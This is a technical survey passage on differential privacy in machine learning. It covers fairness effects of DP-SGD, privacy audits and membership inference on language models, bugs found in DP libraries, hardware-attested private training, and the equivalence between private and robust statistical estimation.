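The long-tail argument is one reason to expect larger accuracy losses for rare groups, which provide few examples to learn from. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis of small networks, also traces unequal losses to gradient clipping and to differences in the features that identify each group.

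Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of the data and its examples have gradients of length 10, while all other examples have gradients of length 2. The rare group then accounts for 21% of the total gradient length. If DP-SGD clips every gradient to length 1, that share falls to 5%. Clipping therefore reduces the relative influence of the examples on which the model makes large errors. The added noise is also larger relative to the rare group's contribution than to the majority's.

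Researchers argued in 2023 that the unequal losses arise mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for non-private training, and that tuning the settings for DP largely avoids them. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* points out that this work used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and questions whether the finding also holds for accuracy. A model can rank loan applicants equally well in two groups but still make more wrong decisions in one of them if it applies the same cutoff to both.

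Groups can also differ in how well DP protects them. The stated ε limits privacy loss for everyone, but within that limit some groups' records may be easier to detect. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a version of DP-SGD that narrows these differences. In over 90% of cases, it did so without increasing the risk for the better-protected groups. It slightly reduced overall accuracy and did not remove accuracy differences between groups.

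### Starting from a public model

Developers can avoid much of the accuracy loss by pre-training a model on public text without DP and using DP only to fine-tune it on private data. McKenna and colleagues say this is often the better choice in practice, although their scaling laws do not cover it.

Pre-training helps because the model learns grammar and general knowledge before any noise is added. From the private data, it then has to learn only what is specific to the task, which takes fewer noisy steps. In the experiment with invented facts, a pre-trained GPT-2 needed far fewer repetitions than one that started from random parameters.

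A developer who starts with a pre-trained model can also train fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Ramesh and colleagues used, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, the correction is the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 4 and the other 4 by 4,096. DP-SGD then adds noise to 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes the Euclidean norm of the noise about 23 times smaller. LoRA also saves memory because the gradient for each example is much smaller.

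The main objection to pre-training on public web text is that it can still be sensitive. Someone may have posted another person's medical history or address without permission, and people who wrote on a forum years ago may not have agreed to have a language model trained on their posts. The *VaultGemma* report, citing a paper by Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini, warns that calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning used DP can create a false sense of security. The model may memorise personal details during pre-training, and fine-tuning with DP does not erase them. The risk is greater if the developer publishes the model's weights, because attackers can examine them directly.

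Public pre-training can also make private fine-tuning look more accurate than it is. If the supposedly private test data also appeared in the pre-training data, the model may do well because it has already learned them without DP. Ramesh and colleagues used articles from after 2020 to avoid this. A hospital's unpublished records are also unlikely to be in the pre-training data, so results on older public datasets may overstate the accuracy the hospital would get.

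Pre-training with DP only partly answers the objection. VaultGemma's guarantee gives real protection to an address that appears on one web page, but not to one that appears on hundreds. In the *vaultgemma 1b* model card, Google suggests fine-tuning the model on sensitive data, such as medical or financial records. A developer who also used DP for the fine-tuning would have guarantees covering both the web text and the records, but would start from a model that answers 11% of trivia questions correctly instead of 40%.

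## Testing and verifying a privacy guarantee

A stated ε is reliable only if the proof is correct, the code follows the proof, and the company runs that code. Researchers test the proof and the code by attacking trained models. More recently, they have built systems that let outsiders check which program processed the data.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

A membership inference attack is a statistical test. The attacker examines the model and answers "member" or "non-member" for each record. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Under (ε, δ)-DP, every attack satisfies

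TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" when asked whether Alice's record was in the training data. The probability that training produces a model in S is the attacker's true positive rate (TPR) if her record was in the data and the false positive rate (FPR) if it was not. By definition, DP limits how much larger either rate can be than the other.

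The same inequality can show that a claimed ε is too low, because any successful attack implies that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose an attack finds 10% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. The ratio of these rates is 100, so ε is at least about 4.6, ignoring δ and sampling error. A developer who claimed ε = 2 for this model must have made a mistake.

Sampling error can matter a lot. If these percentages come from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the false positive rate is based on a single false positive. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false positive rate as high as 0.56%, so the attack establishes only a lower bound of 2.7 on ε.

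An attack's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of ε. If half of the records are members, the attack above is right only 55% of the time. An attack that flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members is just as accurate, but it gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.2. Researchers therefore usually report the TPR at a low FPR, such as 1%. Many also report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member (0.5 for random guessing).

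### Audits with planted examples

A privacy audit attacks a training procedure to find a lower bound on its ε. The privacy proof gives an upper bound, so if the audit's lower bound is higher, either the proof or the code is wrong. DP has to hold in the worst case, so auditors usually plant examples that are likely to leave a strong trace in the model, such as mislabelled images.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited a new variant of DP-SGD in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, far better than earlier methods. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the usual data and another 100,000 with one extra, deliberately mislabelled image. They guessed that the image was in the training data whenever a model's loss on it was below a fixed threshold. This attack had a true positive rate of 4.922% and a false positive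 rate of 0.174%. At ε = 0.21, an attack with that false positive rate could have a true positive rate of at most about 0.22%. Even after a very cautious allowance for sampling error, the true ε had to be above 2.79.

The guarantee failed because the code clipped gradients after dividing them by the batch size, but calculated the noise as if it had clipped them first. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers confirmed the error and increased the noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They also note that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the original claim.

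Training even 1,000 models is far too expensive for large language models. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proposed an audit that needs only one:

1. Prepare many planted examples and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every planted example, for instance by the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the examples with the strongest signs of membership were included and those with the weakest were left out. Skip the uncertain ones in between.
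5. Count the correct guesses.

Under pure DP, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), as in randomised response. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, ε is at least about 2, at 95% confidence. Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit for a single example still applies when 1,000 examples are tested together, because the coin flips are independent. Group privacy alone would replace ε with 1,000ε in the limit, which would make the test useless.

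A one-run audit of an image classifier with a proved ε of 4 gave a lower bound of 1.8, even though the auditor could inspect the model after every training step. The gap may come from the audit rather than from an overly pessimistic proof. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports that one-run audits of some algorithms do not seem to reach the true ε, however many examples they use. They are still the most practical option in federated learning, because repeated training runs are impractical there, according to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026).

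The result of an audit also depends on the planted examples. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts images pixel by pixel to make them easier to detect. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) have a language model write text examples at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. These examples resemble the private data, here the Enron emails, but are unusual enough to leave a trace in the trained model. They contain nobody's personal data, so auditors can read them freely and insert several copies to measure how much more text leaks when it is repeated.

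Mitchell and colleagues also audit synthetic text. An email planted in the training data may slightly change the wording of thousands of synthetic emails without appearing in any of them. They therefore train a second model on the synthetic emails and check whether it predicts the planted emails better than the ones they left out. This test detected leakage much more reliably than an earlier method based on counting pairs of adjacent words.

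### Errors in privacy software

An attack can show that a guarantee is false, but not which line of code is responsible. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers and compares the inputs to every step that adds noise. If these inputs differ by more than the sensitivity stated in the code, the noise is too small. The tool also checks whether the program takes a different path on the two datasets, because the choice of path can reveal private information.

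The researchers tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. The table gives five examples.

| Library | Error |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Capped extreme values, but then used the original data in the calculation |
| Diffprivlib | Calculated a sensitivity from a feature's lower limit and ignored its upper limit |
| Synthcity | Added no noise at all under certain settings |
| MOSTLY AI | Spent the privacy budget twice but counted it once |
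| Opacus | Used the exact number of training records, which the guarantee treats as secret |

The error in Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, matters mainly for small datasets, whereas the one in SmartNoise could almost completely expose a person with extreme values. The tool found no violations in JAX Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two other libraries for private training.

Using audits, *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) found that developers who reported the wrong guarantee for shuffled batches had overstated their models' privacy by a factor of up to four. With two common variations of shuffling, the leakage was up to ten times what the guarantee implied.

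### Why passing an audit proves nothing

An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so a low result may mean the attack was weak. The SmartNoise error, for example, has no effect unless the data contain an extreme value, so an auditor who planted only ordinary records would miss it. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports a real case in which code divided gradients by the batch size before clipping them. An earlier audit method detected the error when the claimed ε was small but missed it when ε was larger.

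The number of guesses also limits what an audit can detect. Even if an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and all are right, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 5.8. An audit of that size therefore cannot refute a claim of ε = 8, even if the model reveals every record.

The same caution applies to tests for memorised text. VaultGemma did not reproduce any of the training passages that Google tested, but this shows only that one kind of prompt failed to extract them. An attacker who can add training data may be able to make other people's records leak more, and ordinary audits do not test for this.

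### How well attacks on language models work

Audits with planted examples try to measure the worst case. It is much harder to tell whether an ordinary document was in a language model's training data, and early results were misleading. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written since the start of 2023 as non-members. Researchers later showed that a simple classifier based on word counts, with no access to the language model, caught 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on the benchmark. The attacks' apparent success came mostly from differences between old and new articles rather than from information leaked by the model.

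*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by attacking a copy of a model saved partway through training. Texts used before that point are members, and texts scheduled for later are non-members. The training data were in random order, so the two groups differ only by chance. None of the six published attacks tested did significantly better than guessing on open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

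Stronger attacks measure how much difference a document makes by training similar models, called reference models, with and without it. This comparison helps because a model can easily predict a famous poem even if its training data did not include that particular copy, so a low loss proves little by itself. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. When training used each text once, the AUC was 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.55 for one with a billion. Repetition made attacks easier, and for a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

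In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to choose one document from each pair. They then repeated the model's final 50 billion tokens of pre-training with the chosen documents inserted. The original model was trained on the same data without these insertions, so it was an ideal reference.

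For new documents that appeared once, the attack had an AUC of 0.77 but identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Using a better score and a separate threshold for each type of document raised the share identified to 31.4%. A real attacker would not have such a good reference model, but a reference model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as useful. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

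Comparing a model with a reference model is not enough to prove that a document was in the training data, because training on some documents also changes predictions for others. arXiv papers became easier to predict even when they were not among the inserted documents, and this effect was larger than the additional effect of inserting a particular paper.

Attacks become much stronger when they combine several documents. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% significance level had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. A publisher with many articles could therefore get much stronger evidence than a person with one email, provided it also had a good reference model and similar documents that were not in the training data. Documents are also easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack began to detect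 most papers somewhere between four and eight appearances. Further training to turn the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

None of these models used DP, yet a TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1% implies only that ε is at least 1.3. A typical document that appears once may therefore leak fairly little even without formal protection. Unusual documents may still be at risk. The model may also repeat training text whose membership is hard to detect, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect its membership.

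### From ε to the risk of a particular attack

People in a dataset may worry less about membership than about whether someone can identify them, infer a diagnosis or reconstruct their whole record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same bound applies to all three. If an attacker would succeed with probability b without seeing the model, their chance of success after seeing it is at most the true positive rate of the best possible membership test with a false positive rate of b.

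Suppose an attacker uses a model to guess Alice's blood type. If her record was not in the training data, the model cannot add to what the attacker already knows about her, so the guess is right with probability at most b. DP limits how much adding her record can increase the probability of any event, including a correct guess.

As with membership tests, the full trade-off between TPR and FPR gives a much tighter limit on an attacker's chance of guessing a secret than a single pair of ε and δ. Under Gaussian DP with μ = 1 (ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵), if that chance starts at 1%, the single pair limits it to 80%, while the full trade-off limits it to 9%.

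Kulynych and colleagues apply a new bound on attack success to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A bound calculated from ε and δ alone allows the release to increase an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier method based on Rényi DP lowers this limit to 73 points, and the new bound lowers it to 52.

These are worst cases over every possible starting probability. For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the paper puts the increase below 0.001 percentage points. That small increase is weak evidence of privacy, because an attacker who always answers "no" is already right 99.99% of the time and can barely improve. A secret with 10,000 equally likely values is a more informative example. If the census noise behaves like Gaussian DP, an attacker's chance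 of guessing such a secret could rise about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%, although the guess would still usually be wrong.

A tighter bound also lets developers add less noise for the same level of risk. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts and capped the increase in an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record at 15 percentage points. The new bound allowed about 20% less noise than the earlier method, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

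Real attacks are usually less successful than the bounds allow. According to SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, models with an ε as high as 100 often withstand practical attacks. But a company could make its risk look small by assuming an unrealistically weak attacker, so Kulynych and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting such figures justify the starting probability. Like ε itself, the bounds apply only to the chosen unit of privacy.

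### Checking which program ran

A correct proof and error-free code do not protect users if the company runs something else. Noise makes models less accurate, so a company has an incentive to add less than it promises. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's DP system was uploading data with DP switched off.

In principle, a company can prove that it trained a model correctly without revealing the data, with a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. But this can make training take more than 1,000 times as much computation, even for a model with only ten million parameters. A less demanding option is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is protected hardware that can give outsiders proof, called attestation, of which program it is running. Training a language model entirely on a protected processor takes eight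 to nine times as long as on ordinary GPUs, and many older GPUs have no such protection.

Ge and colleagues split the work between ordinary GPUs, which calculate and clip the gradients, and a protected processor, which generates the noise, updates the model and recalculates a random sample of the GPUs' work. If the processor checked 5% of the steps, a company that cheated on 50 steps would escape detection about 8% of the time. The design added an overhead of 4.4% to 14.9% to private training for language models. In the attacks the researchers tried, cheating on fewer than 50 steps brought little or no benefit, but they do not rule out a more effective attack.

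### Google's keyboard system

In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced a system that uses TEEs to train models for Google's phone keyboard. In the older system, phones calculated their own updates to the model, and outsiders could not check what Google's servers did with them. In the new one, phones upload encrypted training data and the servers do the rest:

1. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that itself runs on protected hardware. It checks that the key service's software appears in a public log.
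2. The phone also checks that the log contains the access policy for the data. This policy includes the full text of the permitted training program and digital fingerprints of the software that runs it.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to protected hardware that proves it is running the permitted software.
5. The program trains the model with DP and releases only the noisy results. Anyone can read the program in the log and check how it adds noise.

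The system also has to prevent a training program that restarts after a crash from repeating a round whose result it has already released. Otherwise, Google would receive two results with different noise and could average them to learn more about the data. The key service therefore keeps track of the latest release. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

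For a Japanese language model, the new system collected and used data from 17.8 million devices in about six days. The older system used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days, partly because rarely available phones were less likely to take part.

Daly and colleagues then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a privacy budget of ρ = 0.215 under zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, after adjustment for the same noise mechanism. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion from zCDP gives ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Kulynych and colleagues' bound limits the increase in an attacker's chance of success to 26 percentage points for the new model and 43 for the old one. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two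 months.

Most of the privacy gain comes from the better schedule for using each device's data. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) make that schedule possible without giving Google access to the data, and they let outsiders check the guarantee.

So far, the system has trained only models with up to ten million parameters, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma. Larger models would probably need protected GPUs and faster communication between machines. Google can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so random sampling cannot strengthen the guarantee. The researchers suggest hiding this information in future versions. Although the public log shows which program ran, someone still has to check that its privacy calculations are correct.

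The most serious weakness is the hardware. Google's system relies on protected processors from AMD and Intel, and researchers have broken both. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Attackers could use that secret to forge attestations. SecurityWeek reported that another attack, TEE.fail, works on newer AMD and Intel processors. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and extracts secret keys, including some that can make an unprotected computer appear protected. A computer with such a key could, in principle, run a different program and still get the key service to decrypt people's data.

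TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers. But the company that runs the servers has physical access, and attestation is meant to verify that company's conduct.

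## Private estimation and robustness to corrupted data

Because differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, a private estimate changes little if one person lies or makes a typo. Statisticians call this robustness and have studied it since the 1960s, for reasons unrelated to privacy. Every private estimator is robust to some extent, and there is a general method for making a robust estimator private. When the goal is to estimate a single number, private estimation and robust estimation are almost equally hard.

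### The contamination model

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate some property of a population from n records drawn from it at random. Before the analyst sees the records, an adversary examines all of them and replaces up to a fraction η with anything. The analyst does not know which records were replaced. An estimator is robust at level η, with error α, if its estimate is within α of the true value whatever the adversary does, except with some small probability β.

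With 1,000 heights and η = 1%, the adversary can replace ten records. If each false record is a billion metres, the mean is wrong by ten million metres. The median moves by at most ten places in the sorted list, or about 0.025 standard deviations if the heights follow a normal distribution. This shift is smaller than the median's sampling error of 0.04 standard deviations.

Some error is unavoidable, because no estimator can distinguish two populations if an adversary can make a sample from one look like a sample from the other. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the best possible error is about η + √(d/n), ignoring constants, where η is the fraction of false records and n is the sample size. Once η reaches one half, the false records can form an equally convincing sample, and no estimator can guarantee any accuracy.

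*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also describes weaker adversaries, including one that replaces randomly chosen records with draws from a distribution chosen in advance. The results below are for the strong adversary, who sees everything before changing any records.

### What privacy demands and robustness does not

Dwork and Lei (2009) were the first to connect the two fields, in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*. Robust statistics already used the influence function to measure how much a small amount of contamination at a point x moves an estimate. For the mean, this function is x minus the mean, which is unbounded. For the median of normally distributed data, it never exceeds about 1.25 standard deviations. An estimator with a bounded influence function seems a natural candidate for privacy, because hiding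 one record should take little noise.

However, a robust estimator only has to work on typical samples from a reasonable population, whereas DP has to hold for every dataset. Suppose 501 of 1,001 people have nothing in their bank accounts and the other 500 have a billion dollars each. The median is zero, but changing one record can raise it to a billion. The median's worst-case sensitivity is enormous, so the Laplace mechanism would add enough noise to make the result useless even on ordinary data.

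Robust statistics and differential privacy also measure change differently. If removing Alice's record moves a median income from $52,310 to $52,311, a robust statistician can ignore the change. But anyone who knows the other records can tell from the exact median whether Alice's was included, so a private estimator has to randomize its output.

Robustness is more demanding than differential privacy (DP) in the number of changed records it must handle. Robust estimators often tolerate false records in 5% or 10% of the data. A DP guarantee is weak when many more than 1/ε records change, and 1/ε is usually a tiny fraction of the dataset.

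### Propose-test-release

Dwork and Lei handled unusual datasets by checking for them privately. Their method, propose-test-release, proposes a limit on how much one record can change the estimate, tests whether the limit holds with a margin for the given data, and releases a noisy estimate only if the test succeeds.

They applied it to the interquartile range, the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sorted data. With 10,000 records, the method works as follows:

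1. Divide the possible answers into intervals, each of which ends about 11% above where it starts.
2. Count how many records would have to change to move the interquartile range out of its interval.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this count. If the result is below about 86, give no answer.
4. Otherwise, multiply the interquartile range by a random factor, typically around 11% up or down at ε = 1, and release it.

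If the interquartile range lies near the edge of an interval, changing a few data points may move it into the next interval even though the data are well behaved. The method therefore tries again with the intervals shifted by half their width.

Changing one record changes the count in step 2 by at most 1, so the noise in step 3 hides any one person's effect on the test. If a single record matters a lot in a dataset, the count is close to zero, and at ε = 1 the noise raises it above 86 with a probability below 10⁻³⁶. The method needs a positive δ because of this small chance of failure. For normally distributed data, it takes more than 200 changes to leave the middle of an interval, so the test nearly always succeeds. Together, the noisy steps satisfy DP with three times the ε used in each.

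Dwork and Lei used the same approach for medians and linear regression. According to *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026), later researchers built private estimators from other classical robust methods, such as the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. These methods usually needed a separate analysis for each problem. Propose-test-release works for any robust estimator, but its error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε.

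### From privacy to robustness

The opposite direction follows from group privacy. Suppose a private estimator with δ = 0 is off by more than α with probability at most β on honest data. If an adversary changes k records, this probability rises to at most

e^(kε) × β.

If ε = 0.1 and the chance of a large error on clean data is β = one in a million, 50 false records raise that chance to at most 0.015%, and 100 raise it to at most 2.2%. At ln(1/β)/ε false records, here about 138, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. The estimator has this robustness without any special defence against false data.

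One hundred false records make up 1% of a sample of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a sample of a million. To tolerate 1% false records in a sample of a million at ε = 0.1, an estimator's failure probability β on honest data would have to be below e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) pointed out in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that the best private estimators often achieve failure probabilities this low. For the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution, the number of records needed grows with d + ln(1/β). Lowering β to e^(−d) therefore only about doubles the number needed, and the estimator then tolerates on the order of d/ε false records. When privacy is the main reason more data is needed, the sample size n is about d/(αε), where α is the estimator's error, so the tolerated fraction of false records is roughly α. Up to a constant factor, this is the most that any estimator with error α could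 tolerate.

An analyst cannot easily make a less reliable private estimator more robust by repeating it. Running it ten times and taking the median answer makes the failure probability β far smaller, but ten runs on the same data also use ten times the ε. Since ln(1/β) grows by about the same factor, the number of false records the estimator tolerates stays about the same.

The usual choices of δ are also too large for this argument. With k false records, a positive δ adds up to k × e^(kε) × δ to the probability of a large error. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, this is 0.7% with 50 false records and more than 100% with 100 records. Georgiev and Hopkins therefore focus on pure DP. An estimator with a larger δ may still be robust, but its privacy guarantee does not prove that it is.

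### The inverse-sensitivity mechanism

To make a robust estimator private, one can ask how many records would have to change for the estimator to give a particular answer t. Call this number len(t). The inverse-sensitivity mechanism picks an answer at random, giving each t a weight of

e^(−len(t) × ε/2).

The robust estimate has len = 0 and the highest weight. Changing one record changes len(t) by at most 1, so this is an instance of the exponential mechanism and satisfies ε-DP on every dataset.

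For a list of 1,001 numbers and ε = 1, making the median equal a value 20 places higher in the sorted list requires moving 20 records from below that value to above it. That value therefore has e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, of the true median's weight. If the numbers are evenly spaced, the mechanism typically lands about two places from the median, and lands more than 20 places away about once in 22,000 runs. For normally distributed data, two places are about 0.005 standard deviations, an eighth of the median's sampling error.

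The same mechanism fails for the mean of unbounded numbers. Altering one record can give the mean any value, so every answer except the true mean has len = 1 and the same weight. If the analyst restricts answers to some range, the mechanism picks almost uniformly from that range regardless of the data. Clipping every record to a fixed range solves this, because moving the mean far then requires changing many records.

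The median also requires a finite range of allowed answers, but the range can be very large. For an answer above the largest number in the data to become the median, 501 records would have to change, so its weight is only e^(−250.5). Over an infinite range, even weights this small add up to infinity.

No other mechanism can avoid this under pure DP. Any dataset of n records can become any other through n changes. Suppose an algorithm gives a nearly correct answer at least half the time on every dataset. By group privacy, it must then give each of those answers with probability at least e^(−nε)/2 on every dataset, including those where the answer is wrong. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the algorithm can distinguish at most 2e^(nε) separate answers.

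### Theorems in both directions

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, proved that the inverse-sensitivity mechanism works for any robust estimator. For continuous answers they use a smoothed version, in which t counts as cheap if there is a cheap answer within a small distance ρ. Otherwise the robust estimate would be a single point with zero probability. Suppose the d-dimensional answer lies within a distance R of the origin, and let

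m = 2 × (d ln(R/ρ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / ε.

If a deterministic robust estimator has error at most α when an adversary corrupts m records, and ρ is at most α, then the private version has error at most 4α. The failure probability rises from β to at most 2β.

The proof bounds the total probability of answers that require m or more changes. Each has a weight of at most e^(−mε/2), and the whole allowed region is at most (R/ρ + 1)^d times as large as the region around the robust estimate, where every answer has full weight. With m as above, these answers therefore have a total probability of at most β. Any other answer is close to one that an adversary could have produced by corrupting at most m records, and the robust estimator's guarantee covers those.

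For a single number with R/ρ = 1,000, β = 1% and ε = 1, m is 23, so the private estimate's error is at most four times that of a robust estimate made when 23 records are false. For 100 numbers, m is 1,391, so the sample must be large enough for the estimator to tolerate that many false records.

Together with the argument from group privacy, this gives an equivalence for one-dimensional problems. Asi and colleagues consider a number in a known range and failure probabilities that shrink like a power of 1/n. Under mild conditions, the smallest possible error under ε-DP is then the same, up to a constant factor, as the smallest possible error when an adversary corrupts a fraction

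η of about ln(n)/(nε)

of the data. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, this is about 69 false records, ignoring constants. Anyone who finds a better robust estimator for such a problem has therefore also found a better private one, and a proof that robust estimation is impossible at some accuracy also applies to private estimation.

### Sample sizes for Gaussian data

In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) independently proposed the same mechanism, focusing on high-dimensional data. They also made it run in polynomial time for Gaussian (normal) distributions, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size.

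The table shows the number of records their fast algorithms need, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. For estimating the mean, the algorithms assume a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and α is the estimate's distance from the true mean. For learning the whole distribution, including how the d variables vary together, α is the largest error in the probability of any event. R bounds the length of the mean, and K bounds how far the variances can be from 1.

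| Task | Pure DP | With a positive δ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | d/α² + d/(αε) + d ln(R)/ε | d/α² + d/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε |
| Whole distribution | d²/α² + d²/(αε) + d² ln(K)/ε + d ln(R)/ε | d²/α² + d²/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε |

The first term in each formula is the number of records needed without privacy. For the mean of 100 variables with α = 0.1 and R = 1,000, this is 10,000. Pure DP adds about 1,700 records at ε = 1 and about 17,000 at ε = 0.1. Of those 17,000, 6,900 are needed because the location of the mean isn't known in advance.

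A positive δ nearly eliminates that last requirement. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, it falls from 6,900 records to 138, and the analyst does not have to choose R. The mechanism gives zero weight to every answer that requires too many changes to the data, which excludes distant answers. This is safe only if the robust estimator is stable on the dataset, so the algorithm first runs a noisy test for stability and gives no answer if the test fails, much as in propose-test-release.

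Learning the whole distribution takes far more data because there are about d²/2 relationships between variables to estimate. For 100 variables with α = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 1.1 million records. For the best earlier algorithm that was fast, private and optimally robust, Hopkins and colleagues list a requirement that comes to about 140 billion records.

### Sum-of-squares methods

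Running the mechanism directly is too slow to be practical, even if the robust estimator is fast, because finding len(t) can require searching every possible way of changing the data. Hopkins and colleagues avoid the search with the sum-of-squares method.

A robust estimator for Gaussian data can look for a large subset of the records that varies in every direction as uncorrupted Gaussian data would. Trying every subset takes exponential time, so the sum-of-squares method replaces the search with a convex optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. Its solutions may not correspond to actual subsets, but they have every property of real subsets that can be proved just by adding up squares of low-degree polynomials, which are never negative. If such a proof shows that any suitable subset has a mean close to the true mean, the solutions also give a mean close to it.

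The algorithm can then replace len(t) with the smallest number of records that must be changed or discarded in this easier problem. This number still changes by at most 1 when one record changes, so the privacy proof works as before. It also has a convex shape that lets the algorithm draw a random answer efficiently.

Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, extended this approach in October 2026 to data in categories, where each person contributes several items. An example is learning how often people use each of k words from m words typed by each person. With everything from one person as the unit of privacy, their algorithm needs about

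k/(α²m) + k/(α√m ε) + k/ε

people. For 1,000 words, 100 items per person, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, this is 7,000 people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier pure DP method needed about as few people but had to search through exponentially many candidate distributions.

The hard part was checking whether people's data vary as honest samples would, because this has to hold for every group of words, and 1,000 words form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Kamath and colleagues found a single matrix condition that covers all of them. Their algorithm also tolerates some people whose entire contribution is false. This is easier when each person contributes more items, because averages of 100 honest items vary only a tenth as much as single items, so a false contribution must be closer to the honest ones to go undetected.

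Sum-of-squares algorithms that run in polynomial time can still be slow in practice because they have to solve very large optimisation problems. Georgiev and Hopkins distinguish them from "truly efficient" methods that avoid such problems.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

In d dimensions, the general theorem of Asi and colleagues allows the best private error to be about d times the best robust error. This gap appears because the method for making a robust estimator private starts from one that tolerates about d/ε false records, whereas a private estimator that fails 1% of the time is only guaranteed to tolerate about 5/ε. The gap disappears for Gaussian means because the best private estimators fail with probability only about e^(−d). Other problems may have a real gap.

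Hopkins and colleagues give an example in which the best robust estimator does not lead to the best private one. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate every coordinate of a Gaussian mean to within α, and so measures error by the worst coordinate. An adversary who corrupts a fraction η of the data can move one coordinate by about η, or many coordinates by much less each. A well-designed estimator's possible answers therefore fill a ball of radius about η. The usual definition of robustness constrains only the error in the worst coordinate, so it would also allow answers anywhere in a cube of the same width. In high dimensions, the cube's volume is far larger than the ball's, and the private mechanism's accuracy depends on the volume of competing answers.

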